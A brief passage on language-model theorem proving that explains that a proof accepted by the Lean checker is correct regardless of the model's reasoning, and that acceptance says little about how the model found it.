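A proof that Lean accepts is correct however the model found it, so the model's own reasoning doesn't have to be sound. Many of its attempts can fail, as long as one passes. For the same reason, an accepted proof is little evidence of whether the model used pointers, tags or something else to find it.
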